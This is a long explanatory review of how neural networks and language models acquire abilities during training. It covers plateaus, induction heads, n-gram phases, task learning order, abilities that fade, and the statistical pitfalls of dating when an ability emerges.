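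A similar delay occurs when one task needs the result of another. In *SGD Learning on Neural Networks*, Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) study a related effect within a single task. Suppose a network receives many inputs, each 1 or −1, and has to learn the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, which depends on only three of them. It can find x₁ from the first term, then use it to find x₂, and then x₃. If the function is x₁x₂x₃ alone, no single input is correlated with the answer, so the network has to find all three together.

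Abbe and colleagues define a function's leap as the largest number of new inputs that the network must find in one step. The leap is 1 for the first function and 3 for the second. They conjecture that training time grows roughly as d^max(leap, 2), where d is the total number of inputs. Doubling d would then multiply the training time by about four for the first function and eight for the second. They prove a version of this for two-layer networks learning a class of functions with normally distributed inputs, under technical conditions on the training. They also show that these networks find the relevant inputs in sequence.

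A training curve alone may not show whether a task was learned late because it was rare or because it depends on another task. One way to find out is to make the later task more common in the training data. If it was late only because it was rare, the network should learn it earlier, perhaps even before the other task. If it depends on the other task, the network should still learn it second.

### Attention as a bottleneck

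Transformers also show plateaus on tasks where every example follows the same rule. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, trained a transformer with one layer and one attention head to read 16 numbers and produce 16 outputs. The first output is a copy of the first number, and each later one is the sum of two neighbouring numbers modulo 17. The network soon learned to copy the first number, but its loss then plateaued until it abruptly learned the sums. In multi-digit addition, a network learned early to predict the leading digit of the answer, which is just the final carry (0 or 1). A single score for the whole task would largely hide these partial solutions.

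To compute the sums, the attention head has to put its weight on the right pair of numbers. Gopalani and Hu found that the share of attention on the right positions rose from near zero to about 0.8 over the run. Much of the change was gradual. Between steps 50 and 150, this share increased noticeably while the loss barely fell.

To check that attention was slowing learning, they multiplied the attention to the right positions by a constant factor from the start of training. A factor of ten shortened the plateau, and a factor of 0.5 or 0.2 made it much longer. They also gave a new network the attention weights and embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens) from a trained one and trained only the remaining layers, which eliminated the plateau. When they supplied the trained feed-forward layer or the embeddings without the attention weights, the plateau remained. These interventions are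 good evidence that learning where to attend causes most of the delay in this network.

During the plateau, the small transformer tended to repeat the same token, and its internal vectors at different positions became nearly parallel. Gopalani and Hu found similarly parallel vectors early in the training of the open language models Pythia and OLMo 2. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the average cosine similarity (1 means exactly parallel) fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. But they didn't alter attention in these models, so they haven't shown that attention is the bottleneck there.

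They also do not explain why attention is slow to learn. One possible reason, suggested by the deep linear network, is that attention scores depend on a product of key and query weights, so small weights in one matrix make the gradient for the other small.

### Where the theory stops

Most of these results come from small networks trained on tasks the researchers designed. Kunin and colleagues say that their procedure's main limitation is that it applies only to two-layer networks, and that real loss curves don't always show steps. Zhang and colleagues found saddle-to-saddle dynamics in simulations of some deeper networks, but they don't know which layers of a transformer would bring new units into use at each stage. Nobody has the list of modes and strengths for ordinary text that they would need to calculate the order in advance.

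The theory also requires small initial weights. If u₀ is 0.1 in the deep linear example, the modes of strength 4 and 2 reach 10% of their final values at about 0.18 τ and 0.19 τ, and the gap between their rises disappears. Zhang and colleagues also saw the plateaus shorten when they increased the initial weights. At intermediate sizes, their networks still learned roughly from simple to complex, but in less distinct steps. Networks with large random initial weights generally don't move from saddle to saddle.

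Training that starts smoothly can still go through stages later. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large initial weights that made it behave like a narrower one. Its loss fell quickly at first, with no plateau, and then went through plateaus and drops.

Adaptive optimizers such as Adam are another complication, because most of the proofs describe plain gradient descent with very small steps. Liu and colleagues tested a loss made of four parts, multiplied by 1, 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 to vary their importance. SignGD reduced all four at the same pace when each part depended on a single weight, but one after another when each depended on a mixture of all the weights. Plain gradient descent behaved identically in both cases. The order of learning with an adaptive optimizer can therefore depend on how skills are spread across the weights, as well as on how common or important they are.

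## Sequences of abilities recorded in language models

The best-documented transition in language models is the formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue repeated patterns. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied 34 transformers during training and found that these heads form early, within a narrow window, and that several other measurements change at the same time.

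### Induction heads

An induction head depends on a head in an earlier layer. Suppose a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again. The earlier head copies information about each token into the next position, so the vector at "Dursley" records that "Mrs" came before it. At the second "Mrs", the induction head uses this record to attend to "Dursley" and makes "Dursley" a more likely next word. This works for any pair of tokens, so Olsson and colleagues tested for it with repeated sequences of random tokens. A transformer with only one layer can't form this circuit because the two heads must be in different layers.

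Induction heads are one way for a model to do in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt without changing its weights. Many papers measure in-context learning by putting a few solved examples of a task in the prompt. Olsson and colleagues used a broader measure, the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts. The difference is larger when the model gains more from the extra context. They also subtract in the opposite order, which makes the score negative.

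The window ran from roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, perhaps 1–2% of the way through training for a large model. The score was below 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats for the rest of training after it. At 0.4 nats, a model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The final score was about the same for models of very different sizes, but one-layer models never came close to it.

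The small bump in the aggregate loss appears in the same window, the only part of the run where the decline in the loss speeds up instead of slowing down. The change is visible in the average because repeated words and names occur in almost every text.

Olsson and colleagues compared the model's predictions for the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book before and after the window. Afterwards, the model was much better at completing "Dursleys", a name that had already appeared several times. It was worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A new ability can therefore raise the loss on some tokens even while it lowers the average loss.

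The matching dates don't prove that induction heads cause the improvement. Models might learn at this point to combine the outputs of different layers, which could help with induction and with other uses of context. Olsson and colleagues tested the connection by changing the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. They replaced the key vector at each position j, which other tokens' queries are compared with, by a mixture of two keys:

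new key_j = σ(α) key_j + (1 − σ(α)) key_(j−1)

Here σ(α) is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning.

The evidence is weaker for large models, where Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints per run and didn't remove any heads. In-context learning may also keep developing after the window, even though the score stays constant. The loss at the 50th token continues to fall, and a model may need new mechanisms to keep the loss at the 500th token 0.4 nats lower.

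### From common words to longer phrases

Induction heads use patterns in the current text. Models also learn, in a regular order, which words and phrases are common in their training data. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) studied 1,418 checkpoints from models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. Some of the models were Mamba and RWKV networks, which process text without a transformer's attention layers.

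The researchers compared each checkpoint's predictions with n-gram probabilities. An n-gram probability is the chance of a word given the n − 1 words before it, estimated from counts in the training data. For n = 1, it is the word's frequency. For n = 2, it reflects patterns such as "York" often following "New". The comparison covered more than 110,000 words in sentences that were not in the training data. In every model, the predictions matched word frequency most closely at first, then two-word statistics, and so on up to five words.

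These statistics overlap, since a common word also tends to have a high five-word probability. To separate their effects, Michaelov and colleagues fitted the log-probability that a model gave each word as a weighted sum of three things: the word's log frequency, its log five-word probability, and how similar its meaning was to the words before it. The changes in the weights fell into three phases:

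1. The weight on frequency rises sharply from about zero, and the weight on similarity rises too.
2. The weight on frequency falls while the weight on five-word probability rises.
3. All the weights change more slowly and begin to settle.

When the weight on frequency peaked, the three predictors together explained 86–98% of the variation in a model's log-probabilities. They explained less later, especially in the largest models, but never less than half. The larger Pythia models began to outperform smaller ones on standard benchmarks in the third phase, when these simple statistics explained less of the models' behavior.

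The order of the phases was more consistent than their timing. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. Models trained on the OpenWebText dataset reached the phases in fewer steps than Pythia did, although each of their steps used a quarter as many tokens.

Michaelov and colleagues suggest that any network trained to predict the next word may have to pass through these phases. The evidence is thinner outside transformers, because the Mamba and RWKV models had at most 169 million parameters and trained on only about two billion tokens, fewer than Olsson and colleagues' models needed to form induction heads. The phases are also trends in a statistical fit, so they don't show when a model became able to do a particular task. However, Michaelov and colleagues cite earlier research in which heads that copy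 patterns from the prompt formed only after a model had learned n-grams from its training data.

### Named stages in a single run

A series of abilities is easier to identify when researchers design the task. In *In-Context Algebra*, Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on lists of facts such as "kc = f", where each letter stands for a member of a mathematical group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two members to give a member of the same set, just as adding hours on a clock always gives an hour on the clock. The letters' meanings change from one list to the next, so the model can't memorise that kc is f and has to work out each answer from the other facts in the list.

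Their main model had four layers and read lists of 200 facts. Its abilities emerged in this order:

| Stage | What the model learned | How it improved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Where the equals signs and commas go | Abruptly |
| 2 | Which letters belong to the same group | Abruptly |
| 3 | To copy the answer from an identical fact, then from one with the letters swapped (ck for kc) | Abruptly |
| 4 | To use the identity element and to rule out impossible answers | Gradually, with both improving together |
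| 5 | To combine several facts using associativity, the rule that (xy)z = x(yz) | Last, and only partly |

The identity element leaves every other member unchanged when combined with it, as zero does in addition. If one letter in a question is the identity, the answer is the other letter. The model learned this rule in two parts. During the second stage it began to favour both letters in the question, which gave it about 50% accuracy. It learned to suppress the identity only in the fourth stage, and its accuracy then rose to nearly 100%. A test that required 80% accuracy would date the whole ability to the fourth stage and miss the part learned in the second.

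In the fourth stage, the model also learned to rule out answers. For example, if xb = g, then xy can't be g for any other letter y. Todd and colleagues suggest that this ability improved together with the identity rule because both work by suppressing wrong answers. They found parts of the finished network that suppress wrong answers in each case, but the shared timing alone doesn't show that one change caused both improvements.

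The order partly fits the idea that networks learn the most useful skills first. Averaged over lists of different lengths, copying an identical fact solves about 68% of the questions in the training data. Copying with the letters swapped solves another 12%, the identity rule another 4%, and ruling out answers another 3%. But the model learned associativity last, although it solves a further 4% that none of the other methods solve. That makes it more useful than ruling out answers on the questions that remain after copying and the identity rule. The finished model correctly answered only about 60% of the questions designed to test associativity. Associativity may be harder to learn, because it involves chaining several facts together.

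The same stages recurred across random seeds and model sizes, and larger models generally had shorter plateaus. This is good evidence that the order is stable on this task.

### The Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* looks for a common learning order in much larger models trained on ordinary text. Its Implicit Curriculum Hypothesis has three parts: models learn simple tasks no later than the tasks built from them, different models learn tasks in a similar order, and tasks that a model represents similarly have similar learning curves.

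The researchers wrote 91 tasks. Of these, 53 are simple, such as copying a string, making a word plural, translating a word or naming a country's capital. The other 38 are composite tasks, most of which chain simple ones together. For example, turning "run" into "RUNNING" requires adding "-ing" and changing the word to capitals. The models came from four families (OLMo-2, OLMo-3, LLM360 and Pythia) and had between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. The researchers tested about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering at most the first trillion tokens of training. In the main comparison, a task counted as emerged at the first checkpoint where the model got more than 80% of the answers exactly right.

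Copying emerged first, along with answering simple questions about what a pronoun refers to. Changing letter case came next, then producing word forms such as plurals, then translation and other tasks that need knowledge. Most of the composite tasks and the harder reasoning tasks came last.

To compare two models, the researchers calculated the rank correlation between their orders, which is 1 if the orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The mean over 45 pairs was 0.81. The lowest value was 0.64, between the smallest Pythia model and the largest OLMo-2 model, and the highest was 0.93. Amber and Crystal, two LLM360 models of the same size, had a correlation of 0.87, although one was trained mainly on natural language and the other on a mixture with much more code.

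The paper's text describes nine models, which would make only 36 pairs, but its table of correlations includes a tenth, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. Excluding that model barely changes the mean correlation, which becomes 0.82.

Composite tasks usually emerged after their parts, as expected. In 54 of 76 cases, the composite task emerged after both parts. In 19, it emerged before one of them, and in three it emerged before both. If the order were random and there were no ties, each of these outcomes would occur about 25 times. The paper doesn't explain how 38 composite tasks produce 76 cases.

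The three strongest exceptions all involve finding a first letter. This may have more to do with the tests than with how models learn. The simple task is to give the first letter of a whole sentence, while a composite task might be to give the first letter of a word's French translation. A model can get that letter right without being able to produce the whole translation, so the composite task could be easier than one of its parts.

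The cases that followed the expected order have the opposite problem. A composite task counts as following the order if it emerges at the same checkpoint as its parts, or if it never emerges. Checkpoints were tens of billions of tokens apart in the longest runs. Tasks that involved writing a word backwards usually stayed at zero throughout training, so their late position shows that they were hard, but not that the model had to learn their parts first.

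### Predicting one learning curve from others

The third part of the hypothesis concerns what happens inside the models. For each task, the researchers averaged a model's internal vectors over prompts that it answered correctly. Then they left out one composite task at a time and predicted its learning curve from the curves of the other tasks, giving more weight to tasks with similar vectors. They skipped tasks whose scores barely changed, which left 26 composite tasks.

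The average R² was between about 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² is the square of the correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so it can be high when the predicted curve has the right shape but the wrong level. The average error in accuracy, which does depend on the level, ranged from 7 to 20 percentage points. OLMo-2 7B's predicted curve had an R² of 0.99 for translating French into English capitals, but only 0.51 for English into French capitals.

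Predictions from simple tasks alone were worse. The average error rose in every model, by a mean of about 13 percentage points, although R² also rose slightly in two of them. The researchers conclude that composite tasks share something that their parts don't capture. Many composite tasks also have similar tasks in the set, such as the same translation in lower case or from Spanish, whose curves would help predict the missing one.

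The method reconstructs past learning and doesn't forecast future abilities. It needs correct answers from the model to calculate a task's vector, so the model must already be able to do at least some of the task. It also needs the other tasks' curves over the same period.

### How detailed is the shared order?

A rank correlation of 0.81 could result from models agreeing only on a rough division into easy and hard tasks. If two models agree on which half of the tasks comes first but order the tasks within each half at random, their expected rank correlation is 0.75. If they agree on the order of three equal groups instead, it is 0.89. The result therefore supports a broad sequence from copying to multi-step problems, but it doesn't show that models agree on the order of tasks of similar difficulty.

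The choice of tasks affects the correlation too. A set that ranges from copying a string to three-step arithmetic will produce more agreement than a set of equally difficult translation tasks, even with the same models. Tasks that no model learns also increase the agreement, because they tie for last place in every model's ranking. The result also depends on how the researchers define emergence. When they measured each task against the model's own best score instead of a fixed accuracy, the mean correlation fell to about 0.5.

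Todd and colleagues also chose which abilities to measure, but they checked how much their list left out. Their five methods for solving the problems accounted for all but about two percentage points of the model's accuracy on the training data. No such check is possible for ordinary text. The evidence for induction heads depends less on which abilities researchers choose to measure, because the bump in the loss and the pivot in the models' predictions are visible without choosing any task. These two signs show that a major change took place, but they date only that change rather than a sequence.

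### Abilities that fade

Models can also lose abilities during training, which a list of onsets does not show. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that in-context learning can emerge and then disappear, even while the training loss keeps falling.

Researchers showed transformers eight images of handwritten characters with labels, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth, so the model could copy their label. But each character had the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the labels in its weights. To test for copying, the researchers replaced the labels with 0 and 1 at random, which made memorised labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above chance, then gradually fell as the model came to rely more on memorised labels.

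Deeper models also showed this decline. It was slower when there were more characters to learn or when some were moderately more common than others. Penalising large weights seemed to prevent it entirely, at least for as long as the researchers trained. They ran each experiment with two seeds and got similar results. They also saw the decline when they replaced the images with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA language models.

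A follow-up paper, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), reproduced the effect in a two-layer transformer and traced it to particular heads. In-context learning gave way to a hybrid strategy, in which the model had memorized the right label during training but could produce it only if that label appeared somewhere in the prompt. The paper also cites two other 2024 reports of in-context learning fading, by Anand and colleagues and by He and colleagues.

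The second-layer heads, which copy a label to the output, hardly changed during the switch. When Singh and colleagues put the final second-layer weights into earlier checkpoints, the model behaved almost as before, except at the very start of training. The first-layer heads changed from attending to the previous token, as in an induction circuit, to attending to the current one. So an induction head can remain in the second layer after the ability it first supported has disappeared.

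The two strategies also help each other. On data that only in-context learning could solve, a new network stayed on a long plateau. Given the second-layer weights from a finished run, it learned quickly. Weights from a network trained only on the hybrid strategy also worked, but only if they came from the middle of its run. The slower hybrid strategy therefore builds a component that allows in-context learning to emerge first, and the hybrid strategy later replaces in-context learning.

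Singh and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a small mathematical model. It learns four vectors, a, b, c and d, by reducing the loss

L = (‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The starred vectors are the targets, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while the hybrid strategy needs d, b and c, so b and c represent the shared second layer. The last term penalises having both a and d. Because μ is positive, only the hybrid strategy can bring the loss to zero. However, d takes longer to learn because it has 160 entries and a has 20. In simulations, the network nearly learns a and then loses it as d grows.

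If μ is zero, both strategies can bring the loss to zero, and the faster one should last. To imitate this in a real transformer, Singh and colleagues made in-context learning easier. They replaced the matching image in the prompt, which had been a different drawing of the same character, with an exact copy of the image to be labelled. In-context learning then persisted in the two-layer model and showed no sign of declining in a 12-layer one.

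Neither paper tested a large language model. Ordinary text has a huge number of different words, a few very common and most rare, and both properties slowed the fading of in-context learning in the 2023 experiments. Singh and colleagues suggested that this might be why nobody had yet reported the fading in large language models. Researchers can also easily miss it by ending training too soon. An earlier study with the same settings ended after 500,000 steps, before in-context learning had peaked, and so recorded only its rise.

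## Finding when each ability appears

When an ability counts as having appeared depends on the criterion, so two groups can test the same checkpoints and report that the abilities appeared in different orders. Reporting onsets without error ranges can also lead readers to infer an order that the data don't support.

### From test scores to an onset

The basic procedure has four steps:

1. Give the same n questions to every checkpoint and record the share p that the model answers correctly.
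2. Calculate the standard error of each score, √(p(1 − p)/n).
3. Before looking at the curves, choose a criterion well above the score that guessing would give, such as 50% accuracy.
4. Find the last checkpoint that scores at least two standard errors below the criterion, and the first one after it that scores at least two above. The onset probably lies between them.

With 200 questions and an accuracy near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true accuracy (the score on an unlimited supply of similar questions) of 43% to 57%. Halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

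Scores also fluctuate between checkpoints. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the accuracy of models with a billion parameters on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, varied within a 1.7-point range over the last 30 checkpoints. The benchmarks that fluctuated most at the end of a run also tended to fluctuate most throughout it, so an evaluator can use the last checkpoints to judge which tests are noisy.

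On a small test, an ability can seem to appear when the model is only guessing. The tests in *What do Language Models Learn and When?* had between 5 and 1,000 questions. On a test with 12 true-or-false questions, a model that guesses has a 1.9% chance of scoring above 80% at a given checkpoint. If its guesses at 20 checkpoints were independent, it would have a 32% chance of passing at least once. Requiring three passes in a row almost eliminates this problem, but it excludes abilities that first appear at either of the last two checkpoints.

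### Comparing the criteria

Suppose that one model's accuracy levels off at 40% and another's at 90%, and that both follow smooth S-curves. After t billion tokens, the weaker model scores 40/(1 + e^(−(t−50)/12)) percent and the stronger one 90/(1 + e^(−(t−70)/20)) percent. The stronger model scores higher throughout training, but two of the criteria give it a later onset:

| Criterion | Onset in the weaker model (billion tokens) | Onset in the stronger model (billion tokens) |
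|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of 50% | Never | 74 |
| Accuracy of 20% | 50 | 45 |
| Half of the model's own best score, which is also the midpoint of its S-curve | 50 | 70 |
| Greatest acceleration | 34 | 44 |

An absolute threshold means the same thing for every model, so it suits questions about what a model can do. But the threshold is partly arbitrary, and one set at 50% misses a weaker model's rise to 40%.

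A threshold relative to the model's own best score detects that rise, but it is lower for the weaker model. If the threshold is half of the best score, it is 20% for the weaker model and 45% for the stronger one. At 50 billion tokens, the weaker model counts as having the ability with a score of 20%, while the stronger one does not with a score of 24%. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* suggests that this is why the order of tasks was consistent across models only under absolute thresholds.

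The relative rule also makes an onset depend on later training. If the stronger model's run had stopped at 80 billion tokens, its best score would have been 56%, and its onset would have moved from 70 billion to 54 billion tokens.

Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, instead look for the point of greatest acceleration. For a score f and a chosen distance Δ, they find the time t that maximises

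[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)]

This quantity is the gain just after t minus the gain just before it. On a smooth S-curve with a small Δ, it peaks about 21% of the way up, so this rule dates the start of a rise rather than its middle. Chen and colleagues applied it to BERT, a language model that fills in missing words. They found two separate changes within one steep drop in the loss, first in the model's attention to grammatically related words and then in its score on a grammar test.

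However, the formula combines three scores and counts one of them twice, so it magnifies noise. With 200 questions and accuracies near 50%, the result has a standard error of about 8.7 percentage points if the three errors are independent. The formula also returns a date even for a curve with no transition.

The midpoint rule fits an S-curve to all the scores, so it is less sensitive to any single score. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, used it to find when four models learned each of 611 words. They measured each word's surprisal, which is its loss in bits, at about 200 points in training. A word counted as learned when the fitted curve was halfway between the surprisal from random guessing and the lowest surprisal the model reached. This rule is also relative, so it has the same weakness.

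Dating a word by when its surprisal reaches the halfway value also assumes that the word is learned in one step. *Babysit A Language Model From Scratch* (2024) reports that surprisal often levels off partway down, near the value expected from the word's frequency alone. If a word's surprisal falls from 15 bits to 10, stays there, and later falls to 5, the halfway value is on the plateau. A tiny fluctuation could then move the date from one end of the plateau to the other. The paper therefore fits a curve with two steps.

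### When two onsets can't be ordered

Suppose that researchers test two abilities every 20 billion tokens, with 200 questions each:

| Billion tokens | 20 | 40 | 60 | 80 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability A | 8% | 22% | 47% | 74% | 88% |
| Ability B | 5% | 15% | 53% | 79% | 90% |

By the four-step procedure, abilities A and B each emerged between 40 and 80 billion tokens, and their order is unknown. B first scores above 50% at 60 billion tokens and A at 80 billion, but drawing straight lines between the measured scores reduces this gap from 20 billion tokens to about 4 billion. At 60 billion tokens, the scores differ by only 6 points, and the standard error of that difference is 5 points, so chance could easily explain it.

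With 2,000 questions per test, the standard error of each score would fall to 1.1 points. The same scores would then show that B passed 50% before 60 billion tokens and A passed it afterwards. But if both abilities had passed 50% between the same two checkpoints, the researchers would need more checkpoints to tell which passed it first, because more questions would help only with assumptions about the shape of the curves.

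The spacing between checkpoints also makes it harder to tell whether a change was sudden or whether two changes coincided. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) places a change in generated text between about steps 230 and 250 in all five seeds. By contrast, *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (2026) reports that two measurements inside Pythia-1.4B jump simultaneously between steps 256 and 512. Those are neighbouring checkpoints, so the jumps could be many steps apart.

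Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend strongly to the first token whatever the text. In OLMo 1B, the share of heads acting as sinks rose from 7% to 70% between neighbouring checkpoints at 117 and 264 billion tokens. Xu calls this a sharp transition and describes the rise in Pythia 1B as gradual. Yet Pythia's share rose from 11% to 30% between 6 and 21 billion tokens, about three times as fast per token as OLMo's average between its two checkpoints. The contrast depends partly on the choice of checkpoints, which were much further apart late in training.

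Coarse checkpoints are enough to separate two onsets that are far apart. Xu found the first induction heads in OLMo at 23 billion tokens, well before sinks made up half of the heads.

### Smoothing and logarithmic axes

Smoothing a curve can move its onset. Suppose a model is tested every 20 billion tokens and scores 0% up to 60 billion tokens and 90% from 80 billion onwards. Averaging each score with its two neighbours gives 30% at 60 billion tokens, 60% at 80 billion and 90% at 100 billion. On the smoothed curve, a 20% threshold puts the onset at 60 billion tokens, when the model still gets every question wrong, while an 80% threshold delays it to 100 billion. Heineman and colleagues made comparisons between models more reliable by averaging over checkpoints, but averaging near an onset makes the onset harder to date.

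A logarithmic time axis can make steady improvement look sudden. Suppose accuracy rises at a constant rate from zero to 100% over 100 billion tokens. On a logarithmic axis from 1 million to 100 billion tokens, the curve stays below 10% for the first four-fifths of the plot, then climbs to 100% in the last fifth. *Triple Phase Transitions* (2025) describes a sudden surge in accuracy after about 1 to 10 billion tokens, but the end of that range is ten times as far into training as its beginning.

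The axis also affects fitted midpoints. If an ability emerges between 10 and 100 billion tokens, the middle of that range is 55 billion on an ordinary axis and 32 billion on a logarithmic one. Researchers often fit curves on logarithmic axes, as in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) and *Learning Words by Simulating Worlds* (2026). This makes sense for comparing abilities with very different onsets, because later rises often last longer. But a steep slope on a logarithmic axis means rapid improvement for each proportional increase in data, not for each additional token.

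Plotting the same scores on both axes is a simple check. Chen and colleagues went further and plotted against the overall size of the weights instead of training steps, and the transitions they had found remained.

### Changes in learning rate and data

Many curves can jump together because engineers have changed how they train the model. The clearest evidence comes from changes to the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a training run of an 8-billion-parameter model from LLM-jp-4, a Japanese family of language models. Engineers created three branches of the run, ending at about 2.1, 4.2 and 6.3 trillion tokens, and lowered the learning rate in each. The report shows that test scores rose rapidly in every branch once the learning rate began to fall.

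Scores rose sharply again when the developers lowered the learning rate after about 10 trillion tokens, especially on mathematical word problems and on hard reasoning questions that the model answers step by step. An ability could therefore pass a threshold in one branch while the main run was still below it at the same number of tokens.

Even the shape of the learning rate's decline affects benchmark scores. *WSM* (2025) compared runs that started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same 100 billion tokens, but lowered the learning rate to zero along different curves. The runs ended with different scores. Some evidence also suggests that part of the gain from lowering the learning rate doesn't last. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models trained with a falling learning rate scored better before fine-tuning on example answers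 but worse after it.

The evidence on the data mixture is less direct. Elgaar and Amiri (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, trained Pythia models on the same text in random order and in three sorted orders. One sorted order ran from rare words to common ones and also put more computer code near the beginning, more medical abstracts in the middle and more general web text near the end.

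That ordering lowered final accuracy on one type of grammar question by an average of about 14 points compared with random order. Sorting by the variety of verbs raised accuracy on another type by about 9 points. These are final scores, so they don't show how much earlier or later the abilities appeared. We also can't tell from them how much of the effect came from word frequency and how much from the changing mixture.

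If several curves rise just as the learning rate or data changes, that change is a better first guess at the cause than several separate transitions. Researchers can test this by resuming from the checkpoint before the change and training without it. If both the learning rate and the data changed, they need to vary each one separately.

### Dividing a run into hidden states

Software can also look for changes without anyone choosing a threshold, but standard methods can miss many of them. *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder* (2026) tested three such methods on networks that learn without labelled examples. Even the best combinations of method and measurement, chosen after the results were known, detected only 9 of 26 declines within ten epochs (passes over the training data), and they also gave false alarms. The measurements were indirect signs of quality, so the methods might work better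 on test scores.

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, divided whole training runs into phases with a hidden Markov model. This statistical model assumes that a run is always in one of a few hidden states. Each state produces its own typical range of measurements, and the chance of moving to another state depends only on the current one.

The model's inputs are 14 statistics of the network's weights at each checkpoint, such as their average and variance, but not its loss or test scores. For most tasks, Hu and colleagues trained a network 40 times with different seeds and fitted the model to 80% of the runs. They used the rest to choose the number of states, with a penalty for each extra state. The fitted model assigns a state to every checkpoint and gives a "training map", a diagram of the states and the moves between them.

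One task was addition modulo 113, on which small transformers show grokking. The map had six states. Some runs went directly from the first state to the one in which they generalised, while slower runs passed through one or two other states first. Hu and colleagues call these detour states, because some runs skip them and those that spend longer in them tend to learn the task later. The overall size of the weights fell by about 1.7 standard deviations on the direct route, while the slower routes began with a fall of about 0.6 or 2.1 standard deviations.

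The share of time spent in each state explained 98% of the variation in when accuracy on held-out problems passed 90%. Some of this fit is expected, because a run that learns late has to spend more time in the earlier states. Hu and colleagues also say that the result is not a forecast.

The detours came from the training setup rather than the task. When Hu and colleagues used smaller batches and added layer normalization to the network, which rescales its internal vectors, the network learned about 30 times faster and the detours disappeared.

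Hidden states don't correspond one-to-one with abilities, so the number of states doesn't show how many transitions took place. In the original addition runs, the network memorised its training examples within the first state, so no boundary between states marks that change. Conversely, the method found five states in runs on an image-classification task, although learning there was smooth.

van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, applied the method to 50 Pythia runs, with five states for each model size. All but two runs moved through the states in a simple sequence. The two exceptions, both of the 410-million-parameter model, returned to earlier states and had sudden spikes in their loss.

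The boundaries didn't match the first signs of ability. The models began to give non-random answers around step 1,000, but in the four smaller sizes the first boundary came, on average, between steps 2,000 and 7,000. Van der Wal and colleagues leave open whether the boundaries correspond to new abilities or circuits. They note that the early boundaries may vary too little between seeds to reveal a connection, so researchers may have to intervene in training to find one.

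Elgaar and Amiri fitted a single five-state model to training runs of a 14-million-parameter network with all four data orders. The runs went through the states in the same order but spent different amounts of time in each. At least in very small networks, data order can change when these broad phases begin without changing their sequence.

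## When the metric creates the jump

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that the choice of score explains the emergent abilities that others had reported in large models. Their evidence concerns model size, but their argument also applies to training time, so a single ability can have two different onsets depending on the score.

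### One ability with two onsets

Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability p, independently of the other tokens. The chance that an answer of L tokens is entirely right is then p^L. The expected number of wrong tokens is L(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For answers of ten tokens:

| p | Chance that all ten tokens are right | Expected number of wrong tokens |
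|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.11 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.35 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's errors fall by more than half, but its exact-match score rises by only about 11 points. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls by less than one, but the score rises by more than 50 points.

Two tests can depend on the same p but require answers of different lengths, such as one token and ten tokens. The model reaches 50% on the short test when p is 0.5 and on the long test when p is 0.93. If p follows the S-curve 1/(1 + e^(−(t−50)/12)), with t in billions of training tokens, the two onsets are at 50 and 82 billion tokens. An evaluator who uses a 50% criterion would record two abilities, although only one quantity in the model has changed.

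In this example, exact match delays the rise more than it sharpens it. The long test goes from 10% to 90% in 38 billion tokens, and the short one in 53 billion. The same is true of Schaeffer and colleagues' model, in which the loss per token falls as a power law with the number of parameters N. This makes p equal to exp(−(N/c)^−a), where a and c are positive constants. Raising p to the power L gives the same formula with c multiplied by L^(1/a), so a longer answer shifts the whole curve to the right on a logarithmic size axis without changing its shape. If a is 0.5, a model needs 100 times as many parameters to reach the same score on ten-token answers as on single tokens. Part of the apparent suddenness comes from which model sizes are plotted, because the small models score near zero and the next one may score much higher.

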